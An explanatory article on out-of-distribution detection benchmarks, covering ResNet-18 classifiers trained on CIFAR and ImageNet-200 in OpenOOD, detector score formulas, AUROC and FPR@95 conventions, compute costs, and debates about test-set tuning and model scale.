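# Small ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR and ImageNet-200 as a testbed for out-of-distribution detection

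## What out-of-distribution detection is and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model belongs to none of the classes the model learned in training. Image classification is the usual setting. A classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, even if the picture shows something that is not on the list. A detector added to the classifier flags such pictures. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the examples of a foreign and possibly allergenic material on a food-sorting line and an autonomous car that encounters an unexpected emergency scene. Images that belong to the classifier's classes and come from the same source as its training data are in-distribution (ID).

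Much of the research compares detectors on small networks. The standard choice is ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a 200-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. The open-source benchmark OpenOOD standardised this set-up, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the version now in general use.

### An apple in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier

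CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose we show a picture of an apple to a ResNet-18 trained on these classes. The network has one output for each class and none for "something else". Its ten probabilities always add up to one, so one of the classes, say "frog", still gets the highest probability, which may be 0.9.

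A detector adds a score S(x), a number for how unfamiliar the image x looks, and a threshold λ. The rule in Zhang and colleagues is

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

An ideal system does two jobs under this rule. It flags the apple, and it still sorts the dogs and trucks into the right classes. The second job is ordinary classification, so nearly all of the research goes into choosing S. (Plenty of papers turn the score round. In Krumpl and colleagues, for instance, a high S means "familiar" and the rule flags whatever falls below λ. Nothing of substance changes, but anyone who copies a formula from one paper into another's code has to check the sign.)

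In practice, an image is OOD if its true class is not one of the classifier's classes. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied a broader one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD with respect to a reference distribution if nearly all of its probability mass lies in regions where the reference has practically none. Cars are OOD for a dataset of animals because a picture of a car with the label "car" has zero density in the animal distribution. Painted dogs also meet this definition when the reference is a distribution of dog photographs, which has next to no density for paintings. The benchmark nevertheless counts them as ID for a classifier of dog photographs.

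Covariate shift is a change in how images look that doesn't change their class, such as blur, a drawn style or a different way of collecting photographs. Zhang and colleagues hold that a detector should tolerate it. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and that flagging blurry dogs throws away correct answers, since the classifier usually withholds its answer on a flagged image. Current detectors tolerate covariate shift poorly. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected images to the ID side of a test on ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC, a measure of separation on which guessing scores 50%.

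The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the classifier gets many shifted images wrong. Adding them to the test set lowers the accuracy of the same ResNet-50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18) from 76.18% to 54.35%. A detector that flags a shifted image will therefore often be flagging a wrong answer, which some users would want. But catching the classifier's mistakes is a different task from spotting unknown classes, and Krumpl and colleagues measure the two separately. One figure measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers on ID images. Others measure how well it separates OOD images from the ID images that the classifier got right and from those it got wrong. The question does not arise for the standard benchmark, since its ID test images are not deliberately shifted.

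Open-set recognition is a closely related field. According to the earlier benchmark paper, *OpenOOD* (2022), it differs from OOD detection only in its evaluation protocol. Open-set papers tend to split one dataset into known and unknown classes, for example six classes of CIFAR-10 against the other four, while OOD papers train on the whole dataset and take the unknowns from other datasets.

### Logits, penultimate features and nine scores

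A ResNet-18 passes an image through its convolutional layers and arrives at a vector of 512 numbers, the penultimate features h(x). The last layer turns this vector into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits:

$$z(x)=W\,h(x)+b$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities,

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

where c is the class in question and the sum runs over all classes. Almost every popular detector starts from z, from h or from both. In the formulas that follow, a higher S always means less familiar, which is why several of them carry a minus sign that many papers leave out.

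The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=-\max_c p_c(x)$$

The idea is that an unfamiliar image tends to spread its probability over several classes. The weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Take a three-class network and two images, one with logits 6, 2 and 1, the other with 2, −2 and −3. Both get a top probability of 0.976, although the first image excites the winning class far more strongly. The maximum logit score (MLS) keeps that information by skipping the softmax:

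$$S_{\text{MLS}}(x)=-\max_c z_c(x)$$

Now the two images score −6 and −2, and the second counts as the less familiar.

Temperature scaling stays with probabilities but divides every logit by a constant T first:

$$S_{\text{Temp}}(x)=-\max_c \frac{e^{z_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in 2017 to make a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy, and they fit the temperature T on held-out ID images. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two images a detector ranks as more familiar, and detection depends only on that ranking. For example, an image with logits 3, 1 and −9 has a top probability of 0.88, below the 0.91 of an image with logits 3, 0 and 0. At T = 3 the order reverses, with top probabilities of 0.65 and 0.58, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the number of rival classes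 and less to the strength of the nearest one. The gain in practice is small. On the harder OOD datasets for CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.27% for MSP and 80.90% with temperature scaling.

The energy score, which OpenOOD abbreviates to EBO, pools all the logits. With the temperature at its usual value of 1 it reads

$$S_{\text{EBO}}(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{z_c(x)}$$

The energy score is a soft version of the maximum logit. Its sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most C times that term, where C is the number of classes, so energy and maximum logit can differ by at most log C, about 2.3 for ten classes. As expected, the two perform almost alike on CIFAR-10. Energy scores 87.58% and maximum logit 87.52% on the harder OOD datasets, and they score 91.21% and 91.10% on the easier ones. Listing both in a table as separate successes is close to counting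 one idea twice.

Other detectors leave the logits aside and measure how far h(x) lies from the features of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance score (MDS) fits a bell-shaped cloud, a Gaussian, to each class. Every class c has its own mean μ_c, and all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary in each direction:

$$S_{\text{MDS}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

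The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where training features hardly vary. An image is unfamiliar if it is far, in this stretched geometry, from even the nearest class. The trouble is that some of that distance has nothing to do with class. An image can be odd in ways that push it away from all the class means at once, and an ID image can be odd in the same ways. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS) of Ren and colleagues therefore fits one more Gaussian to all training features together, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and subtracts the distance to it:

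$$S_{\text{RMDS}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)\;-\;(h(x)-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_0)$$

On CIFAR-100, that subtraction raises the AUROC on the harder datasets from 58.69%, not far above guessing, to 80.15%. On CIFAR-10, it raises the AUROC from 84.20% to 89.80%.

The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It scales each feature vector to length one and takes the distance to the k-th closest training vector:

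$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x)=\left\lVert \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}-\hat h_{(k)}\right\rVert$$

Here ĥ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest of the scaled training features. If even the k-th neighbour is close, the image lies in a region of feature space with many training images. The detector has to store and search the features of all the training images, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or about 25.6 million values. Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on ImageNet images and place KNN among those that can take orders of magnitude longer than MSP at test time. They also warn that stored training features are vulnerable to privacy attacks.

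ReAct and ASH edit the features and then compute logits and an energy score as before. ReAct, from Sun and colleagues, clips every feature at a ceiling t, which comes from a percentile of the activations on ID images:

$$\bar h_i(x)=\min(h_i(x),\,t),\qquad S_{\text{ReAct}}(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{(W\bar h(x)+b)_c}$$

The reasoning behind clipping is that OOD images sometimes drive a few features to abnormally high values, and those few are enough to produce a large logit. Clipping caps these values and has little effect on ordinary ID images.

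ASH (activation shaping), from Djurisic and colleagues, works at the other end of the range. For each image it sets a large share of the features to zero, the smallest ones, and simplifies or rescales the rest. In the variant ASH-B every surviving feature takes the same value, s/n, where s is the sum of all features before pruning and n the number of survivors. ASH-S keeps the survivors' own values and multiplies them by a common factor,

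$$\tilde h_i(x)=h_i(x)\,e^{\,s/s'}\ \text{for the survivors},\qquad \tilde h_i(x)=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

where s′ is the sum after pruning. The energy score then uses the edited vector in place of h(x). The bet is that a few strong features carry the class and the long tail of weak ones is mostly noise. Papers do not agree on what to call this family. Krumpl and colleagues list ReAct and ASH as hybrids of features and outputs, whereas Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, put them in a group of activation- and weight-based scores.

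### Detectors that leave the classifier alone, and methods that retrain it

All nine scores are post-hoc detectors, which means they work on a trained classifier without changing its weights. The project's code repository, OpenOOD (2022), provides ResNet-18 classifiers from three training runs for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, so anyone can try a new score without training a network. Every post-hoc detector in the CIFAR-10 results has the same ID accuracy, 95.06%, so any difference between two of them must come from the score.

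Training methods instead change how the network is trained. LogitNorm normalises the logit vectors during training and testing to curb overconfidence. RotPred adds a second output head that learns to predict how far an image has been rotated, and the detector uses both heads. Outlier exposure (OE) shows the network outlier data during training, which are OOD images from classes that must not appear in the test, so that it learns to treat them differently. Each method needs its own training run, and the resulting network may be a worse classifier. Accuracy usually drops by less than one percentage point, but CSI, a method built on contrastive learning, reaches only 61.60% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.25% for standard training.

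The groups are not cleanly separated. Zhang and colleagues class OpenGAN as a post-hoc detector, although it trains a generative network on the classifier's features. Some post-hoc detectors also use OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues recommend post-hoc detectors partly because they need no prior exposure to OOD data, but they tune the adjustable ones on a validation set that contains OOD images, as OpenOOD also does. Most post-hoc scores can also be computed on a network produced by a training method, though a score that suits one training recipe may fail on another.

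### AUROC on eight images

A detector's scores have no natural unit, so an energy of −11 means nothing by itself. Researchers instead judge a detector by how well its scores separate ID test images from OOD ones. Suppose higher scores indicate that an image is more likely to be OOD, and four ID images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, while four OOD images score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The detector has separated the two sets reasonably well, except that one ID image scores higher than two of the OOD images.

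AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The OOD images at 0.7 and 0.9 each beat all four ID images, which makes eight wins. Those at 0.4 and 0.5 each beat three and lose to the ID image at 0.6, which makes six more. The AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. Ties count half, as in the formula that *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives:

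$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(S_{\text{OOD}}>S_{\text{ID}})+\tfrac12\Pr(S_{\text{OOD}}=S_{\text{ID}})$$

The name comes from a second way to compute the same number. This method lowers the threshold step by step and records the share of each pile that the rule flags at each step.

| Threshold λ | OOD images flagged | ID images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 25% |
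| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the OOD column on the vertical axis against the ID column on the horizontal axis gives a curve with a height of 50% over the first quarter of the width and 100% over the rest. The area under the curve is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

The AUROC in the example is close to real results. On CIFAR-10, MSP averages 88.03% across the near-OOD datasets, which are the benchmark's harder group, and 90.73% across the far-OOD datasets, the easier group. An AUROC of 50% means that the score ranks images no better than chance. A Mahalanobis variant that combines several layers of the network gets only 46.31% on the near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, so on average it scores the unknown classes as slightly more familiar than the known ones. An AUROC far below 50% can also be caused by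 a bug. For instance, reversing the sign of the eight scores in the example gives 12.5%.

AUROC compares one ID image with one OOD image at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each, although the proportion matters in a deployed system. With λ set to 0.4, the detector in the example catches every OOD image and flags a quarter of the ID images. If one image in a hundred is OOD, a hundred images produce about 26 flags, of which one is correct. Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the proportion of OOD images. With OOD as the class to find, the eight images in the example give an AUPR of 88.75%. Replacing each ID image with ten copies lowers AUPR to 62.9%, while AUROC stays at 87.5%.

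### FPR@95 and the class that counts as positive

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a single demanding threshold, the one that gives a 95% true positive rate. The name FPR@95 is used for two different calculations.

One way is to lower the threshold until the rule flags 95% of the OOD images, then measure the share of ID images it also flags. With four images, 95% means all four, so the threshold must drop to 0.4. The rule then also flags the ID image at 0.6, and the error is 25%. The other way is to raise the threshold until the rule accepts 95% of the ID images, then measure the share of OOD images it also accepts. The threshold must then be above 0.6, so the rule accepts the OOD images at 0.4 and 0.5, and the same detector with the same scores has an error of 50%.

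The meaning of FPR@95 depends on which class a paper calls positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, by analogy with anomaly detection, where the goal is to find anomalies. Their FPR@95 is therefore the share of ID images mistakenly flagged as OOD. Many papers instead treat ID images as positive. Rozumnyi and colleagues, for example, set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass, and their FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that also pass. The first OpenOOD paper, from 2022, also treated ID images as positive, so the benchmark's convention changed between versions.

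Several papers have criticized this inconsistency. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) divides earlier work between the two conventions and notes that FPR and AUPR differ between them. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) finds studies that cite one another but switch between the two calculations without explanation. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves the result for each of the 16 pairs unchanged. The other common names refer to the same two errors.

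| Error | On the eight images | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| ID images flagged when the rule catches 95% of OOD images | 25% | FPR@95 in Zhang and colleagues; FNR@95 in *No True State-of-the-Art?*; FPR95 with the subscript OOD in the maritime paper |
| OOD images accepted when the rule accepts 95% of ID images | 50% | FPR@95 in Rozumnyi and colleagues; FPR95 with the subscript ID in the maritime paper |

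The name FNR@95, for false negative rate, comes from *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), which treats ID images as the positives, so a flagged ID image is a false negative. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the complement of the second error, the share of OOD images caught when the detector flags 5% of ID images, which is also 50% here.

Even careful authors sometimes misstate the definition of FPR@95. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks that takes its metrics from OpenOOD, treats OOD images as positive but defines FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. If OOD is positive, the false positives are the ID images flagged as OOD, and their share is always 5% when 95% of ID images are correctly accepted. The FPR@95 values in the results therefore cannot fit both statements.

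It is more practical to fix the share of ID images accepted than the share of OOD images detected. A user can set the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images with ID images alone, before the system encounters anything unknown, and that threshold stays the same across OOD datasets. The threshold that detects 95% of OOD images changes with each dataset and can't be chosen in advance, because setting it requires examples of the OOD images. The false-alarm rate at that threshold is still informative, since it measures how often a detector would wrongly flag ID images if it had to detect nearly all OOD images.

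Software libraries also differ in which class they count as positive. In pytorch-ood, *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels OOD images 1 and ID images 0, while the evaluation code of another library, detectors, does the reverse. OpenOOD's two papers disagree, so it is safest to test the installed copy by passing the eight scores to the function that computes the metrics. If AUROC is 12.5%, the function is written for scores that are higher for familiar images, and the scores need a minus sign. Once AUROC is 87.5%, an FPR@95 of 25% means that the code counts OOD as positive, and 50% means that it counts ID as positive.

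## Why researchers test on small models trained from scratch

Many researchers start with a ResNet-18 because it takes little compute to train and dozens of other methods already have results on it. Training it from scratch on CIFAR-10 also ensures that it has not already seen out-of-distribution classes such as apples. AUROC and FPR@95 can also be computed for larger networks, so researchers could instead run every comparison on a classifier for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, which is closer to what people deploy.

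### The cost of an epoch

The cost of training depends mostly on how much arithmetic the network does per image and how many images it processes. A convolution with k-by-k filters that turns c₁ channels into c₂ channels on an output grid of H by W positions takes

$$k^2\,c_1\,c_2\,H\,W$$

multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). In the version of ResNet-18 for 32-pixel images, the first layer takes about 2 million, the first group of blocks 151 million, and each of the three later groups 134 million. That makes 0.56 billion per image. The version for 224-pixel photographs takes 1.8 billion, only about three times as much for 49 times as many pixels. It shrinks the picture to a 56-by-56 grid before the first group of blocks, whereas the CIFAR version keeps the full 32 by 32. The usual figure for ResNet-50 at 224 pixels is 4.1 billion.

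The table gives the compute for one epoch, which is one pass through the training images. The figures are the compute per image multiplied by the number of images, not measured running times.

| | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Multiply-adds per image | 0.56 billion | 1.8 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Training images | 50,000 | about 260,000 | 1.28 million |
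| Multiply-adds per epoch, forward pass | 28 trillion | 470 trillion | 5,250 trillion |
| Relative to CIFAR | 1 | about 17 | about 190 |

An epoch on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50 therefore takes about 11 times as much computation as one on ImageNet-200. The backward pass in training roughly triples every figure without changing the ratios. Actual running times will differ somewhat because graphics cards process small images less efficiently and large photographs take longer to load.

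Zhang and colleagues tested 14 training methods alongside standard training. Three runs of each on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come to 90 runs. If each run took no more computation than standard training, then by the ratio of 190, all 90 together would need about half the computation of a single ResNet-50 trained for the same number of epochs on ImageNet-1K.

Some methods take far longer than standard training. The first *OpenOOD* paper, which mainly used two consumer graphics cards, reports total times on CIFAR-100 of 46 minutes for G-ODIN, a method that changes the classifier's output layer, and 9.6 hours for VOS, which generates artificial outliers during training. Multiplying these times by 190 gives about six days for G-ODIN and about 75 days for VOS. This extrapolation is crude, but it helps explain why the 2022 benchmark left training methods out of its ImageNet results.

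Saving compute is a much weaker reason to test post-hoc detectors on small models. Anyone can download a trained ResNet-50, and running it once over the roughly 130,000 ID and OOD test images of the ImageNet-1K benchmark takes about a tenth of the forward computation in one training epoch. Repeating the training with different seeds takes much more compute. Zhang and colleagues did three independent training runs per method everywhere except on ImageNet-1K, so their ImageNet-1K scores have no estimate of how much they would change with another seed.

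### From the 2017 baseline to OpenOOD v1.5

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for these experiments in their 2017 paper on MSP. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes that paper's task as telling images of one dataset from images of several others. This framing lets authors choose their own datasets, and they chose different ones.

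A survey by Zhang and colleagues of more than 100 recent papers from the leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences shows how differently researchers tested OOD detectors. Its chart has a box for each paper, with a column for each ID dataset and coloured blocks for the OOD datasets paired with it. The boxes vary, which means the papers followed no common standard. Hatching marks the papers with unrealistic or flawed test data. Two well-known examples of flawed data are LSUN-R and TIN-R, whose images contain resizing artefacts, so a detector can score well on them by reacting to the artefacts instead of the picture's content. The chart gives no summary statistic, so it is hard to say how bad the situation was, but it shows that a number from one paper often had no comparable number in another.

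Letting researchers choose their own test datasets also makes selective reporting easier. *OpenOOD* reports that some methods were tested only on datasets where they did well, and that even papers that used the same datasets preprocessed the images differently. Scores on some tests were above 99%, where a further gain of 0.2 points means little.

A more serious fault was tuning on the test data. Zhang and colleagues list several detectors that did this, including ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input image, and OpenGAN, which uses a generative network. If a detector has an adjustable temperature, for example, its author can pick one value for photographs of house numbers and another for textures, and report the better result on each. A deployed system can't do this, because nobody knows in advance which kind of unknown image will arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues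 had made the same complaint in 2019 and declined to compare their detector with methods tuned this way.

When tuned on separate validation images, ODIN scores 82.87% on the near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, five points below the MSP baseline it was meant to improve on. OpenGAN scores 53.71%, close to guessing. The networks and datasets also changed, so tuning may not explain all of the drop from the original scores, but the results cast some doubt on those scores.

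The 2022 version of OpenOOD put 35 methods into one codebase, with ResNet-18 as the network for CIFAR and common training settings. It ran each method only once, for lack of computing power. It also had a data leak, because the outlier data for training was the entire Tiny ImageNet training set, and Tiny ImageNet was also one of the near-OOD test datasets. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 version, later wrote that this overlap turns detection into ordinary supervised classification.

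Despite the leak, outlier exposure (OE) reached only 76.4% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, and the 2022 paper concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary. The score was probably low because Tiny ImageNet also contains some of the CIFAR classes. OE trains a network to be unsure about its outliers, so it was training the network to be unsure about some classes it was supposed to recognise. Its ID accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.4%. In v1.5, which removed the overlapping classes, OE has the best near-OOD score in the CIFAR-10 table, 94.82%, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 76.84%. The two editions of the benchmark, a year apart, therefore supported opposite conclusions about whether outlier data helps.

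OpenOOD version 1.5 appeared in June 2023 with a public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). It covers 40 methods on six benchmarks, runs each method three times, adds ImageNet-200, and uses separate OOD classes for training, validation and testing.

### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns only from in-distribution images. A detector that flags an apple as out-of-distribution therefore does so without any training on apples. This control is looser on ImageNet-200, because the backgrounds of its photographs contain many unlabelled objects. Outlier methods deliberately train on extra classes, but the benchmark specifies which ones they may use.

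With a pretrained network, researchers can't be sure that the OOD classes are new to it. SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K, contains 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that many researchers use for pretraining. A network that trained on ImageNet-21K before it learned the 1,000 ID classes may well have seen labelled examples of the same categories used as unknowns in the test. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, so it is hard to name an everyday class that is certain to be new to it.

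Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment. Their classifiers for photographs with several objects started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so they picked 20 OOD classes that appear in neither the ID datasets nor ImageNet-1K. This method works when the pretraining set has a published list of classes, but it helps little when a model was pretrained on web captions.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) made the best early case for large pretrained models in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They took a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that uses attention instead of convolutions, pretrained it on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. They used CIFAR-10 images as the unknowns. With a Mahalanobis score, the network reached an AUROC of 96% on this pair of datasets, up from a previous best of about 85%. The researchers also got about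 96% when they tried to sort the images themselves. They argue that large-scale pretraining makes a network rely less on shortcuts, which are superficial cues that happen to separate the training classes.

The paper's experiments allow an informed guess about how much of those 11 points comes from better features and how much from earlier training on cats, ships and trucks.

- A ResNet-50 with the same pretraining data scored only 81.71%. Exposure to the classes is therefore not enough by itself.
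- A ViT pretrained without labels scored 88.78%. A labelled one, stopped early so that it had about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, scored 93.05%, which suggests that labels are worth around four points.
- Deliberate exposure is powerful. When the authors trained a simple classifier on the ViT's features with a single example image from each unknown class, the AUROC rose to 98.7%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of including the unknown classes in the pretraining set, which would require changing only that and holding everything else fixed. Someone who wants a working detector may not care what caused a better score, but a researcher testing whether a method can detect classes absent from all of the model's training data has to, and a small network with a known training set is the safer choice for that test.

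Architecture and better accuracy alone don't seem to produce the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K. Both classify about five points more accurately than ResNet-50, but neither was clearly better at detection. DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large image collection without labels, beat a supervised network of the same size in all their OOD comparisons. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were unclear. DINOv2 and CLIP are also the models for which exposure is hard to rule out.

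### The objection from scale

Small benchmarks may lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this concern in 2019 when they introduced the maximum logit score. For example, a network with 1,000 classes might be given a photograph of a dog that could be either of two similar breeds. If both breeds get a logit of 10 and all other classes get 0, the top probability is 0.49. If an unfamiliar object gets a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the rest, its top probability is 0.75. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) therefore ranks the unfamiliar object as more familiar than the dog, while the maximum logit ranks them correctly. This seldom happens on CIFAR-10, where few classes are so alike.

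The measurements fit this account. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues found an average AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit, a negligible difference. With a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, the averages were 76.0% for MSP and 85.8% for the maximum logit.

The later benchmark partly supports them. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues report that the maximum logit beats MSP by 4.3 points on far-OOD data but by only 0.4 on near-OOD data, where the task is hardest. On the CIFAR-10 near-OOD datasets, it is half a point worse than MSP. A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have missed a real improvement, though a less general one than the 2019 figures suggest.

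Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, directly tested how the number of classes affects OOD detection. They trained the same type of 101-layer network on random sets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, with 700 training images per class. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images that MSP wrongly accepted rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. They reason that every added class is one more thing an unknown image might resemble. To address this, *MOS* sorts the classes into groups, such as animals and plants, and gives each group an extra "others" output. An image that lands in "others" for every group counts as OOD. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites this work as evidence that approaches developed on CIFAR may not carry over to ImageNet.

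But the rise from 17% to 77% shows only that the task gets harder, not that small tests pick the wrong method as best. If every detector lost the same amount, CIFAR results would overstate performance and still rank the methods correctly. In this experiment, though, the grouped method lost much less than MSP as classes were added. On the iNaturalist plant photographs, MSP's error rose from 21.02% to 63.36%, while the grouped method's rose by only 4.76 points. So the gap between two methods can depend heavily on scale, and most of it would not appear in a test with few classes.

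Results in v1.5 slightly weaken the objection. On ImageNet-1K, the grouped method scores 72.85% on near-OOD and 82.75% on far-OOD data, below plain MSP at 76.02% and 85.23%. This is not a direct refutation, because the network and most of the test datasets differ from those in the original paper. Still, the method's full-scale advantage disappeared when the set-up changed, as an advantage found on CIFAR might. Testing whether rankings in general carry over to ImageNet-1K requires measurements across many detectors, which later work supplies.

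### ImageNet-200 and current use

Zhang and colleagues write that datasets such as ImageNet are obviously more important than CIFAR, and they present ImageNet-200 as a way to study larger problems with a manageable amount of compute. It has full-size photographs and 200 classes, and it uses the same OOD datasets as ImageNet-1K, so researchers can compare results on the two. For example, MSP's score on near-OOD data drops from 83.34% on ImageNet-200 to 76.02% on ImageNet-1K, as Huang and Li would predict.

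VOS and NPOS, which both train with artificial outliers, needed too much compute for the benchmark team to run on ImageNet-1K, but both have ImageNet-200 results from three runs. CSI, the contrastive method, needed too much compute even on ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-1K the team didn't train from scratch. It used published weights where it could and otherwise fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 for 30 epochs. By the arithmetic above, one such fine-tuning run takes slightly more compute than three complete 100-epoch runs on ImageNet-200.

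This is a sensible but incomplete answer to the objection. The number of classes, the network and often the training procedure all differ between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, so when a method does well on one and badly on the other, we can't tell from the comparison which difference was responsible.

New papers still use the testbed. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) proposes a training method that controls the length of feature vectors and evaluates it on OpenOOD v1.5 with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, mainly using ResNet-18. Abrahao reran the competing training methods in the OpenOOD code with three seeds each. The scores for a standard network on CIFAR-10 agree with those of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal. LogitNorm, however, reaches only 89.74% on near-OOD data with MSP as the score, compared with 92.33% in the benchmark's own table. The difference may come from training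 length, since Abrahao's table specifies 200 epochs instead of the benchmark's 100, and Abrahao reports that LogitNorm gets worse with longer training. Shared code makes such discrepancies easier to see than they were before 2022.

Post-hoc work also relies on the OpenOOD benchmark. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a new detector with earlier ones. The detector records the range that each internal measurement takes on clusters of training images, then counts how many of a new image's measurements fall outside those ranges. OpenMIBOOD (2025) also relied on OpenOOD for its metrics. These papers are too few to estimate what share of the field uses the testbed, but it was clearly in active use in the first half of 2026.

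Zhang and colleagues announced plans for a version 2 that would add object detection, image segmentation and language tasks. In January 2026 the newest release on the project's leaderboard page was still v1.5, and Abrahao used that version in May.

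## Choosing the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues standardize the images as well as the code. For each benchmark, they specify which images to use for training, tuning and testing, and which OOD images a training method may use as outlier data.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | about 260,000 | about 1.28 million |
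| ID validation images | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 5,000 |
| ID test images | 9,000 | 9,000 | about 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Near-OOD test sets | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | SSB-hard, NINCO |
| Far-OOD test sets | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| OOD validation images | 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | 1,763 from OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
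| Permitted outlier data | TIN-597 | TIN-597 | ImageNet-800 | none |

The validation and test figures for ImageNet-200 are estimates. ImageNet's official validation set has 50 images per class, or 10,000 for 200 classes, and the other three benchmarks set aside a tenth of their test images for validation. Taking the validation images from the test set leaves the training set intact, so anyone can use a network that has already been trained.

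MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, Textures contains patterned surfaces, and Places365 contains scenes. iNaturalist contains plants, and OpenImage-O is a varied selection from Open Images. A group's score is the unweighted average over its datasets, so the 5,879 images of NINCO have the same total weight as the 49,000 of SSB-hard.

### Overlapping classes

Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, shares some classes with CIFAR, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of its images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They removed 1,305 Places365 images for the same reason. With another 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images set aside for validation, about 7,800 of its 10,000 test images remain.

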